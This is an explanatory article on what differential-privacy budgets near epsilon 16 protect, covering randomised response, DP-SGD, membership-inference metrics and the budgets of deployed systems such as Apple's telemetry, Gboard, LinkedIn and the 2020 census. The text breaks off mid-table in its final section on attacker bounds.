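# Differential-privacy budgets near epsilon 16: the protection they give and the accuracy they cost

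## What epsilon measures and how a model is trained under a privacy budget

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that requires the result of a computation on personal data to be much the same whether or not any one person's data is included. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the result may differ, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006, and Apple, Google, Meta and the US Census Bureau have since used it. Analysts who publish simple statistics, such as the mean of a column, typically keep ε below 1, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a guide by Google researchers. Several deployed systems nevertheless report values near 16. Most of these collect data or publish statistics, and few train models.

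### Randomised response

Randomised response, a survey method some forty years older than the definition of differential privacy, is the easiest way to see what a given epsilon permits. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for asking people about things they would rather not admit. The textbook chapter *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes a version with coins. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

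Someone who has the embarrassing property therefore says "yes" three times in four, and someone who lacks it says "yes" one time in four. A single "yes" is weak evidence, because the coin may have produced it. The researcher can still estimate the share of people who have the property. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", that share must be about 30%, because three quarters of 30% plus one quarter of 70% is 40%.

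A biased coin turns the method into a dial. Let each person answer truthfully with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) and falsely otherwise. A "yes" is then exactly e^ε times as likely from someone for whom it is true as from someone for whom it is false. (The fair-coin version has a ratio of three, which makes its ε about 1.1.) The chance of a false answer falls very fast as ε grows:

| ε | e^ε | Chance of a false answer | False answers expected among 10,000 people |
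|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | about 27% | 2,689 |
| 8 | 2,981 | about 1 in 3,000 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 8.9 million | about 1 in 8.9 million | 0.001 |

In a randomised-response survey of 10,000 people at ε = 16, almost certainly every recorded answer would be true, and no respondent could plausibly claim that the coin had changed theirs. This is the harshest reading of ε = 16, because randomised response uses the whole budget on one yes/no answer. Most systems divide ε among many numbers or training steps, and some also combine each person's contribution with others in a sum, so an observer may get far less evidence about any one person than ε = 16 permits.

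### The definition

Randomised response deals with one answer from one person. The general definition covers any randomised computation, for which the literature uses the word "mechanism". A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets are identical except for one record. The probabilities come from the mechanism's random draws, while the data stay fixed. S can be any event an observer might notice, such as a published average above 40 or a model that gives a particular sentence a high probability. The condition applies to every neighbouring pair in either order, so (leaving δ aside) one record can neither raise nor lower the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, so the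 output cannot depend on the data, which makes it perfectly private but useless.

The bound holds for any observer, even one with unlimited computing power, exact knowledge of the mechanism and any amount of outside information. Without access to the original data, nobody can weaken it by processing the output further. This property, called post-processing, extends a guarantee on the training process to everything people later do with the model.

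The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that break the ε limit. In the worst case, a mechanism could, with probability δ, produce an output that occurs only when a certain record is present, which would reveal the record's presence with certainty. If each of n records runs that risk, the expected number of exposed people is δ × n, so Ponomareva and colleagues advise a δ well below 1/n, for example 1/n^1.1. A δ of 1 in 100,000 suits a dataset of a few tens of thousands of records, but in a dataset of a million it would allow ten such exposures on average. The mechanisms in common use do not fail this badly. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, some larger ε still holds when the stated ε fails.

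The usual way to satisfy the inequality is to add noise in proportion to the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the answer. A count has a sensitivity of 1. Noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak, gives a guarantee with δ = 0 if its scale equals the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 1, a published count then has a standard error of about 1.4 people. At ε = 16, rounding the noisy count to the nearest whole number gives the true count in all but about one release in 3,000.

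The strength of the guarantee at a given ε depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Some analysts form a neighbouring dataset by adding or removing a record, others by replacing one. In a sum of values between −1 and 1, removing a record changes the total by at most 1, but replacing −1 with 1 changes it by 2. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore count a guarantee under replacement as roughly twice as strong as one with the same ε under addition or removal, and warn against comparing ε values across the two definitions.

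### Whose data, and who adds the noise

The definition of differential privacy leaves open what counts as a "record". Designers choose this privacy unit, which can be one training example, everything one user contributed, or one user's data for a single day. The choice affects the protection at least as much as the size of ε does. The group privacy theorem converts a guarantee for one record into a weaker one for several. If a mechanism protects single examples at ε = 2 and a user may contribute up to 20 of them, the theorem guarantees that user only ε = 40. The δ also worsens, from 10^-24 to about 5 in a million in Ponomareva and colleagues' example.

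In the basic application of private training to a language model, the unit of protection is one row of a training batch. A technical setting determines the row's length, so the same ε protects 32 tokens (word fragments) in one model and 128 in another. A sentence that occurs in several rows gets correspondingly weaker protection.

Who sees the raw data is equally important. Under central differential privacy, a trusted collector pools everyone's data, computes the result and adds noise before publishing it. Under local differential privacy, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so neither the collector nor anyone who breaks into its servers sees the raw data. Randomised response is the original local method, and *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) uses its name for the whole class of local algorithms.

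Local noise reduces accuracy far more than central noise because it is added to each person's answer separately. Suppose 10,000 people answer a yes/no question at ε = 1. A trusted collector can publish the count with a standard error of about 1.4 people. With randomised response at the same ε, the standard error from the random answers alone is about 96 people. This gap partly explains why local systems use values of ε that look alarming next to central ones. A local ε also bounds what the collector can learn from one person's own report, while a central ε bounds what the public can learn from the pooled result.

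Distributed differential privacy is an intermediate approach in which each device adds a little noise and a cryptographic protocol or secure hardware reveals only the sum. Each device needs to add only about 1/√n of the noise that the local approach requires, where n is the number of devices, but users must trust the protocol.

### Repeated releases

Two statistics that are harmless separately can reveal private information together. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, then hires a man named Rick and updates the average to $505,000. Because both averages are exact, anyone can work out that Rick earns $630,000.

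With noise in both figures, the calculation no longer works, but each release still reveals a little information. Composition is the rule for combining these losses. Under basic composition, two releases from the same data that satisfy (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂) differential privacy together satisfy (ε₁+ε₂, δ₁+δ₂). A system's privacy budget is the total loss it allows for one privacy unit. If the releases use data from separate groups of people, the losses do not add, and the largest single ε applies to everyone.

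Suppose a phone answers the same yes/no question every day by randomised response with ε = 2 and fresh randomness each time. Each answer is false about 12% of the time, which gives a single day's answer reasonable protection. The total is ε = 16 after eight days and 60 after thirty. About 36% of users will happen to answer truthfully on all eight days, and their eight identical answers are 8.9 million times more likely if the reported answer is true than if it is false, the largest ratio that ε = 16 allows. The operator could truthfully report a budget of 2 per user per day, 16 per user for eight days, or 60 per user for a month.

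### Training a model with noisy gradients

A trained model can also reveal the data it was trained on. Fioretto and colleagues describe how Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, trained a chatbot on messages from the country's largest messaging service. The company had tried to remove personal information, but the chatbot repeated private conversations to its users.

The standard remedy is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) gave it the form now in general use, in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Ordinary training runs through thousands of small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples, computes for each the gradient (the direction in which a change to the model's weights would most increase its error), averages the gradients and moves the weights a little the opposite way. One might hope to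 train as usual and add noise to the finished weights. But for a neural network nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move the final weights, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. DP-SGD controls the influence of each example at every step instead:

1. Sample a batch. The algorithm picks each training example independently, with a probability q equal to the intended batch size divided by the size of the dataset. The random choice is itself protective, since an observer cannot know which examples took part in a given step.
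2. Clip. It computes the gradient of each example separately, and scales down any gradient longer than a set length C until its length is C. A shorter gradient stays as it is.
3. Add noise. It sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every coordinate, and divides by the batch size. The number σ is the noise multiplier, the size of the noise relative to the largest influence that one example can have.
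4. Update. It moves the weights one small step against this noisy average.
5. Account. A running tally, the privacy accountant, records the privacy loss of the step and at the end reports the total as an ε for the chosen δ.

The model can still learn because the noise hides what any one example contributes but not what many examples have in common. Suppose a model is trained on 60,000 examples in batches of about 600, with C = 1 and σ = 4. One example can shift the average gradient by at most 1/600, while the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 4/600. If all 600 gradients point the same way, their average can reach a length of 1, which is 150 times that standard deviation.

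The clipping length C does not affect the final ε, because the noise is scaled in proportion to C. Under the usual assumptions, once δ is set, ε depends only on the noise multiplier σ, the sampling probability q and the number of steps T. As a rough guide, ε grows in proportion to q√T/σ, so quadrupling the number of steps doubles ε and doubling the noise multiplier halves it. Engineers often start from a target ε and use software to find the σ that achieves it.

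Adding up the privacy loss of each step over thousands of steps gives a total too large to be useful, so Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, which gives a tighter bound by tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss. For a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 1 in 100,000, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, while the moments accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same noise and the same model. A reported ε is therefore an upper bound on the leak, and part of its size may come from the method of calculation. These methods also assume that the observer sees the noisy gradient of every step, although most models are released only in their final form.

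Other reported values are too low. The calculation assumes that each batch is a fresh random sample, but most training software shuffles the dataset and works through it in order because this is faster. Abadi and colleagues did this too, although their analysis assumed random sampling. Ponomareva and colleagues call the practice common but inaccurate, and note that the best proven guarantees for shuffling are weaker. Trial runs on the private data to choose settings such as the learning rate also use up privacy budget, and a careful report counts them.

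Basic DP-SGD protects single examples. A variant protects users by computing an update from all of each user's data, clipping that update as a whole, and adding noise to the users' combined updates. This variant is common when the data stay on people's phones.

### What the guarantee covers

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, describes the guarantee as a promise from the data holder to each person in the dataset that letting a study use their records will bring them neither harm nor benefit. The promise covers the contribution of one unit, but not facts about a group that the analysis would have found without that unit.

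Fioretto and colleagues illustrate the difference with Rick again, now a smoker in the early 1950s who joins a medical study. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer. Anyone who knows that Rick smokes can now conclude that he is at higher risk, and his insurer may raise his premiums. This is a real harm, but differential privacy does not count it as a privacy violation, because the study would have reached the same finding and caused the same harm without him. Fioretto and colleagues do not deny the harm, but they class it as a question about the ethics of certain statistical inferences, separate from what his own data revealed. A standard that forbade such harm would also forbid the discovery, since any accurate study of smoking has the same effect on every smoker.

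The same distinction applies to trained models. A model trained under a tight budget can still learn that people in a certain postcode tend to be wealthy, and someone can use that to guess the wealth of a resident who never contributed any data. The guarantee also does not cover whether people consented to the use of their data or whether a central collector keeps the raw records safe from thieves.

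### Membership inference and its scores

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, as when every record in the dataset belongs to a cancer patient. The attacker has to tell apart two datasets that differ by one record, which is the same comparison used to define differential privacy. ε therefore caps the success of any such attack, and researchers can use attacks to test how much protection a model has in practice.

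*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) described a method that later work built on. The attacker trains "shadow models" on data similar to the target's, knows which records each was trained on, and learns from their outputs how a model behaves differently on records in its training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random dataset, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from that dataset or a new one from the same population. The attacker, who can query the model and draw more samples from the population, must guess which it is. Most attacks compute a score for the record and call it a member if the score passes a threshold. The simplest uses the model's error on the record, since training reduces error on the records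 it uses.

Researchers have scored these attacks in three ways. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when half the records are members, so blind guessing gets 50%. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, and blind guessing gets 0.5. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is the share of members the attack finds when it wrongly labels only a small share of non-members as members, say 0.1%, and at that rate blind guessing finds 0.1% of members.

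Carlini and colleagues argue for the third measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right about any given user 50.05% of the time. The two have the same balanced accuracy, even though attack A completely exposes one user in a thousand and attack B is useless in practice. Attack A also barely raises the AUC, because most of the area comes from thresholds at which the attacker wrongly flags more than half of the people who weren't in the training data, and no real attacker would use those thresholds.

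The problem also occurs with a real model. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and ran the simple error-based attack on it. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, but among the 1% of pictures it ranked as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. The 1% it ranked as least likely to be members were all non-members, so the attack could reliably identify some non-members but could not reliably identify members. Another attack in their comparison had a lower accuracy, 53.5%, but did better at low false-positive rates.

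The argument for the third score is that it reflects what an attacker can do with the result. If an attack finds 10% of members while falsely accusing 0.1% of non-members, then in a pool with equal numbers of both, about 100 of every 101 accusations are correct. The members it identifies have lost their privacy, however poorly the attack does on the other 90%. An attack that is right 60% of the time on everyone is too unreliable to act on in any particular case. Carlini and colleagues designed their Likelihood Ratio Attack with this in mind. It trains shadow models with and without the target record, fits a bell curve to each group's errors on that record, and checks which curve makes the real model's error more likely. At low false-positive rates, it found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

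*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) reports that the third score has since become the usual one. Measuring it takes a lot of computation, because the game as defined requires training a new model for every guess. In practice, researchers train a few models and test many records against each. The CIFAR-10 experiment had 25,000 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 25 wrong accusations. The strictest rate that Carlini and colleagues propose, 0.001%, corresponds to 0.25 wrong accusations, so researchers cannot measure it with a single model and that many test records.

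## Deployed systems with budgets near 16 and what each number covers

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use local differential privacy to collect some data from customers' devices, such as which emoji they type, but it did not say how large ε would be. Tang, Korolova and colleagues reverse-engineered the software in *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). They found that each item a Mac sent used an ε of 1 or 2, and that the settings allowed a total of 16 across four features, renewed daily. LinkedIn's hiring reports and the 2020 US census have budgets of about the same size, but LinkedIn's covers a single hire and the census's covers a single publication.

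### What Apple's software allowed in a day

A background program on the Mac adds noise to each item as the user produces it, stores the noisy version in a database, and every 18 hours copies some of the stored items into a report for Apple's servers. Tang and colleagues read the database and the reports directly, which anyone with administrator rights can do. They also disassembled the program and used a debugger to follow it as it ran.

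The most useful evidence was in four configuration files. One setting gives the ε for a single item of each type. Another gives how many items of that type a report may include and how much the user's allowance grows each day. To check that the program used the first setting, the researchers changed it and saw the program's behaviour change to match. They could not verify from the compiled code that the noise algorithms were correct as a whole.

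For the four features that Apple had announced, the settings multiply out as follows:

| Feature | ε per item | Items per day, macOS 10.12.3 | ε per day, macOS 10.12.3 | ε per day, iOS 10.1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 | 14 |

Neither system reached 16. The links feature did not yet work on the Mac, which left a maximum of 6 a day, and the iPhone software allowed only one new word a day instead of two. Press accounts of the study therefore give other totals. Wired reported 6 for the Mac, 14 for the iPhone and 43 for a test version of iOS 11. In the test version's report files, Tang and colleagues found that emoji had gone from 1 a day to 20 and that new reports on websites visited in Safari added 10, which raised the iPhone's 14 to 43.

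Even the daily figure is only an average, because unused allowance carries over. Suppose someone agrees to the data collection, types no emoji for 20 days, and then types two emoji in each of ten languages. The software sends ten items in the next report and ten in the one after, so the privacy loss from emoji alone reaches an ε of 20 in about two days. The permitted total is 16 times the number of days since the user opted in, or 480 after 30 days.

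The allowance also doesn't cover the label that gives each noisy item's type. The ε values apply only to the item's content, so the reports reveal which features a person uses and in what language.

According to Wired, Apple replied that the collection was opt-in and that the researchers had been wrong to add up the ε values of different kinds of data. It said it did not link a person's emoji to their health data or build profiles of individuals over time, and that it discarded identifiers such as IP addresses. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the study's authors, answered that differential privacy is supposed to hold even if the company collecting the data behaves as badly as possible. Apple could change its other safeguards without telling anyone.

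Korolova is right about the local guarantee. If the calculation relies on Apple discarding identifiers, users have to trust Apple, which local noise should make unnecessary. But the budget of 16 is a limit on what Apple could learn if it kept every link between reports, and Tang and colleagues did not show that Apple kept them.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired an example of what an ε of 14 a day would allow. Someone has told their phone about a one-in-a-million medical condition, and the phone reports this with ε = 14. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, a single report could raise the odds from one in a million to roughly even, and a second would make the analysts almost certain. The arithmetic is correct, but the example applies the whole daily total to one fact. In the settings that Tang and colleagues found, health data was set to two items a week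 with an ε of 1 each, so a week of reports could raise the odds by a factor of at most 7.4, to about one in 135,000.

### Apple's published parameters

Later in 2017 Apple published its own values in a technical paper, *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, and a short public overview, *Differential Privacy*. The values differ slightly between the two. Both give an ε for each report, but only the overview gives the number of reports per day. The table uses an archived version of the overview that covers iOS 11.

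| Feature | ε per report, paper | ε per report, overview | Reports per day | ε per user per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words (QuickType keyboard) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 or 16 |
| Safari autoplay preferences | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 or 16 |
| Websites that drain the battery | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Lookup hints | not given | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Emoji | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Health data types | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The figure of 16 for QuickType therefore combines the ε from one document with the daily limit from the other. Most secondary sources use it. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines under the pen name Ted, gives 16 per user per day for both new words and autoplay. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, a 2025 survey by Khavkin and Toch, likewise lists 8 per report and two reports a day for both. Apple's paper is the better source for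 the ε of new words, because it shows where the 8 comes from. The phone sends two noisy messages for each word. One encodes the whole word at ε = 2, and the other encodes a two-letter fragment of it at ε = 6, tagged so that the server can match fragments of the same word. By basic composition, the total is ε = 8 per word.

The documents may disagree over autoplay because they describe the noise differently. To report a website, the phone creates a row of 1,024 marks in which one position stands for that site. Before sending the row, it flips each mark at random with a small probability, which the paper gives as 1/(1+e^(ε/2)) and the overview as 1/(1+e^ε). Two different websites produce rows that differ in two positions, so each position can use only half the budget, and the paper's formula is correct for its stated ε. Under the overview's formula, a stated ε of 4 would really be 8, which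 would reconcile the two autoplay values. It would not explain why both documents give 4 for emoji.

This encoding reveals much less about the user than the yes/no answers of randomised response. At ε = 4 the phone flips each mark with a probability of about 12%, so an emoji report contains about 122 false marks besides the true one. At ε = 8 the probability falls to 1.8%, and an autoplay report has about 18 false marks. Even the true mark is ambiguous, because Apple maps 250,000 websites onto the 1,024 positions and about 244 sites share each position. A report can still provide evidence of up to e^8, or about 3,000 to 1, that it came from one particular site rather than another.

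If a user sent the maximum for every feature in the table, the daily total would be 54 with the higher values and 38 with the lower ones. So "16" in Apple's case can mean the total for four features (macOS in 2017) or the value for one (QuickType on iOS 11). Apple has since extended the method to prompts for custom emoji and to choosing synthetic emails for testing its AI features. In describing these uses, Apple says that hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it, but does not state ε.

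### When the server mixes the reports

Apple's server discards IP addresses and shuffles the reports for each feature. If it does this faithfully, anyone who later sees the collection cannot tell which report came from whom, and everyone else's false answers help hide each person's true one. The central ε is then much smaller than the local ε on each report. Ted notes that Apple's figures don't include this effect.

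Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses a related method to discover new words. Each phone adds noise at a local ε of 10, and Google has calculated that the central guarantee after mixing is ε = 0.32 with δ = 10^-10.

Randomised response illustrates how a crowd can lower ε. At ε = 10 each person answers falsely about once in 22,000 times, so a single report is almost always true. If ten million people answer one yes/no question, about 454 of them answer falsely, with a standard deviation of about 21. An observer who sees only the total must detect one person's change against that variation. Treating the variation as Gaussian noise gives a central ε of about 0.32 at δ = 10^-10. Gboard's method is more complicated, so the match with Google's figure is partly luck, but the example shows the size of crowd that produces such a reduction.

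The ε of 0.32 holds only against someone who sees the mixed reports. If the server secretly kept the link between phones and reports, as Korolova suggested Apple could, users would have only the local guarantee of 10. The 0.32 also covers only a single word, and each user may contribute up to 60 words in 60 days. If all 60 went into one release, the group privacy theorem would give that user an ε of only 18.9, with a δ of several per cent or more, which is too large to be useful.

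### Published statistics

LinkedIn's figure comes from labour market reports that the company began publishing during the COVID-19 pandemic. They list the employers with the most new hires, by country or region and by industry. *A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn's Labor Market Insights at Scale* (Rogers, Rivera Cardoso et al., 2020) sets the privacy unit at one hire and uses the central model of differential privacy.

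Each month a given hire counts towards four reports: one for the country, one for the region, and one for the industry within each. Every report uses two noisy counts with an ε of 0.6 each, so the total is 1.2 per report and 4.8 per month, with a monthly δ of 4 × 10^-10. Rogers and colleagues give only this monthly total. But each monthly report covers the previous three months, so a hire made in May appears in the reports for May, June and July. Ted therefore multiplies by three to get 14.4, with δ = 1.2 × 10^-9. The 14.4 is the sum of 24 noisy counts at ε = 0.6, each of which would be considered strong protection by itself.

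The 14.4 for a hire covers only the reports that rank employers. A parallel set ranks job titles with the same budget, so the two together come to 28.8. Adding ε values gives only a loose upper bound, though, and Ted warns that other readings of the paper are possible. Rogers and colleagues assume that nobody changes jobs more than once in three months, which is true of at least 95% of LinkedIn's users. People who change jobs more often get weaker protection.

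Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration published a dataset about human trafficking at ε = 12 and δ = 5.8 × 10^-6. Its records are artificial but reproduce the statistical patterns of real cases. The budget applies to each victim, so a perpetrator who appears in several victims' records gets a weaker guarantee.

The US Census Bureau's ε of about 17 applies to the redistricting data from the 2020 census, the population counts that states use to redraw electoral districts. The Bureau measures its budget in a different unit, ρ (rho), from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. It uses ρ because the same Gaussian noise satisfies a small ε with a large δ or a large ε with a small δ, and a single ρ covers all of these pairs. For one release with Gaussian noise, ρ is 1/(2σ²), where σ is the noise multiplier. The ρ values of separate releases add up, as ε values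 do under basic composition, but they give a tighter bound on the total privacy loss.

The redistricting data have ρ = 2.63, of which 2.56 covers tables about people and 0.07 covers tables about housing. This is equivalent to one release with a noise multiplier of 0.44. Khavkin and Toch give the standard conversion to an ε for any chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

At δ = 10^-5, ln(1/δ) is 11.5, so ε is 2.63 + 2√(2.63 × 11.5), or about 13.6. At δ = 10^-10, ln(1/δ) is 23.0 and ε is about 18.2. The noise and the published tables are the same in both cases, and only the analyst's threshold for ignoring rare outcomes changes.

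The noisy output gives an observer some evidence about whether a person's true record was used, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. With Gaussian noise, this evidence is normally distributed with mean ρ and standard deviation √(2ρ), here 2.63 and 2.29. The ε for δ = 10^-5 lies 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the ε for δ = 10^-10 lies 6.8 above it, so the evidence almost never reaches the census's "17".

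Several other conventions affect the figure:

- **The conversion method.** The formula is slightly pessimistic. For the tables about people it gives 17.9 at δ = 10^-10, while a tighter calculation gives the 17.14 that Khavkin and Toch list. For a Census Bureau release on businesses with ρ = 12.058, Khavkin and Toch report 35.62 and Ted reports 34.92 at the same δ of 10^-5.
- **The order of addition.** The housing tables have an ε of 2.47, and adding this to 17.14 gives 19.6. Adding the ρ values first and converting afterwards gives 18.2 at most.
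- **The neighbouring datasets.** The Bureau defines neighbours by replacement, and many other organisations by addition or removal. If every table puts each person in exactly one cell, replacement changes two cells and removal changes one, so the ρ for removal would be half as large. The ε at δ = 10^-10 would then be about 12.3.

The redistricting data are also only one of six 2020 census releases on Ted's list. The other five have ρ values between 2.5 and 19.8, and all six values add up to 55.4. If one person's record fully affected all six releases, the combined ε would be about 106 at δ = 10^-5.

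### Trained models

Apple's telemetry, LinkedIn's rankings, the census tables and the trafficking dataset are not machine-learning models trained with DP-SGD. Few organisations have documented a budget for a trained model in everyday use, and most of those budgets are lower.

Google's Gboard models, which suggest the next word as someone types, are the clearest case. They use central differential privacy, since a server adds the noise to the phones' combined updates. Ted reports ε values from 0.69 to 10.61 at δ = 10^-5, depending on the language. The model with the largest budget has ρ = 1.86, for which the formula gives an ε of about 15 at the census figure's δ of 10^-10. This is the closest to 16 among the production models for which Ted or Khavkin and Toch give a usable figure, but its ε is that high only at the smaller δ. Google has since cut the budgets, and the more recent models have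 ρ between 0.014 and 0.15.

The privacy unit for these models is one device, but the sources are unclear about the period the guarantee covers. Khavkin and Toch list the unit as one device per 24 hours, but they also describe a timer that makes each phone wait 24 to 72 hours before it takes part again. Spacing out a phone's turns reduces the privacy loss over a whole training run, which suggests that the guarantee covers the run and not just a day. If it covered only a day, the same ε would give much weaker protection.

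Microsoft trained models to suggest replies to emails and chat messages at ε = 4 and δ = 10^-7. Its internal policy limits any user's privacy loss to ε = 4 over six months. The researchers who developed one part of the method mainly used ε = 3 and δ = 10^-10 in their experiments, both smaller than the product's values.

VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google released in 2025, has a much tighter stated guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for the whole of training. That guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, rather than a person. For an author whose work fills eight sequences, the group privacy theorem gives an ε of 16 and a much larger δ. Gboard's ε of 10.61, which covers everything on one phone, may therefore protect a prolific writer better than VaultGemma's 2.

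Google trained Android's text-selection feature with a distributed form of differential privacy, at an ε far above all of these. Ted reports it as "in the hundreds", without an exact value or a stated unit. This ε is more like Apple's local values than Gboard's because it limits what the server could learn, as well as what the finished model could reveal.

The main systems compare as follows.

| System | Kind | ε | δ | Privacy unit and period | Mode |
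|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, new words | Telemetry | 16 (8 per report) | 0 | One user's reports for one day | Local |
| LinkedIn, top employers | Published statistics | 14.4 (4.8 per month) | 1.2 × 10^-9 | One hire, over three monthly reports | Central |
| 2020 census, redistricting tables about people | Published statistics | 17.14 | 10^-10 | One person, one release | Central |
| Trafficking dataset | Synthetic records | 12 | 5.8 × 10^-6 | One victim, one release | Central |
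| Gboard, word discovery | Telemetry | 10 before mixing, 0.32 after | 0 before, 10^-10 after | One word | Local, then mixed |
| Gboard, next-word models | Trained models | 0.69 to 10.61 | 10^-5 | One device, period unclear | Central |
| Microsoft, reply suggestions | Trained model | 4 | 10^-7 | One user, six months | Central |
| VaultGemma | Trained model | 2 | 1.1 × 10^-10 | One 1,024-token sequence, whole training run | Central |

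In the wider set of deployments Khavkin and Toch surveyed, the median ε was 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profit organisations, so values near 16 are high even for deployed systems. Local systems had significantly larger ε values than central ones.

### A public registry

Few users could assemble such a table. By 2017 Cynthia Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan had proposed an "Epsilon Registry", a public record in which organisations would state their parameters and how they chose them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planned to host a registry of deployments from 2026. Ted started his list as a stopgap until such a registry existed, and Khavkin and Toch offer their survey as a step towards one.

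Both lists show why a registry would need to check the entries it collects. For RAPPOR, Chrome's old system for collecting browser statistics, Wired gave Google's own figures as an ε of 2 for any one item and at most 8 or 9 over a user's lifetime. Khavkin and Toch list 25.63 a day, which conflicts with those figures because a daily loss cannot exceed a lifetime limit. Their number is about what 48 half-hourly reports at 0.53 each would add up to. Adding the reports this way ignores that Chrome stored one permanently noisy version of each answer and based later reports on it, so repeated reports could never reveal more than the stored version did.

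The energy-data company Recurve published statistics from household electricity meters with a miscalculated ε of 0.843. It had reduced ε from 6.8 because it used only a random 12.4% of the meters. Ted found that the company had multiplied 6.8 by 0.124. The correct rule multiplies e^ε − 1 by the sampling fraction, adds 1 and takes the natural logarithm, which gives 4.72. He also doubts that Recurve's sampling method qualifies for the reduction. If it doesn't, ε is 6.8, the value that Khavkin and Toch list.

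## What an epsilon of 16 guarantees against the strongest possible attacker

Once an organisation has decided what its privacy budget covers, such as a day of telemetry, a census release or a whole training run, the pair (ε, δ) limits how well any attacker can do. The limit holds even for a worst-case attacker, who may know every record in the dataset except one. In a membership attack, the attacker also has a copy of the remaining record and wants to know only whether the dataset included it.

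At ε = 16, the definition alone allows the attacker to be right up to 99.99999% of the time. Gaussian noise, the kind that DP-SGD adds, lowers this limit to about 93% for a single release when δ is 1 in 100,000.

### From the definition to a limit on attacks

Any attack amounts to a rule that picks out the outputs for which the attacker will say "member". Call this set of outputs S. If D contains the target record and D′ is the same dataset without it, the true-positive rate (TPR) is Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and the false-positive rate (FPR) is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Putting these into the definition gives

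TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The definition also applies to the outputs outside S, and to the two datasets in reverse order, which gives another limit:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 0.27% of members, which is e^ε times the false-positive rate. At ε = 16, e^ε is about 8.9 million, so the attacker could identify almost every member while wrongly flagging one non-member in 8.9 million.

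Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the target record goes into the dataset, so that the attacker starts from even odds. The chance of a correct guess is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. With δ = 0, it is highest when both limits hold with equality, at FPR = 1/(1+e^ε) and TPR = e^ε/(1+e^ε). The chance of being right is then

1/(1 + e^−ε).

The attacker's maximum accuracy is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.9% at ε = 7. At ε = 16, the attacker could be wrong as rarely as once in 8.9 million guesses. A δ of 1 in 100,000 makes almost no difference to these figures. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the theoretical guarantees at ε ≥ 7 "essentially vacuous", but argues that real attackers know much less than the definition of differential privacy assumes.

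Some mechanisms reach the upper limit. Under randomised response, for example, an observer who takes a yes/no answer at face value is correct at exactly the maximum rate given by the formula.

### When the attacker starts with a long shot

Attackers seldom start from even odds, because they usually have some reason to think a person might be in the data. The release then strengthens or weakens that belief. McSherry's one-in-a-million example relied on a rule that Ted states as betting odds. When δ = 0, the odds after seeing the output are at most e^ε times the odds before.

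If an attacker initially thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone is in the data, ε = 16 allows that probability to rise to about 90%.

| Attacker's initial belief | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 | Limit at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 73% | 99.97% | 99.99999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 75% | 99.99% |
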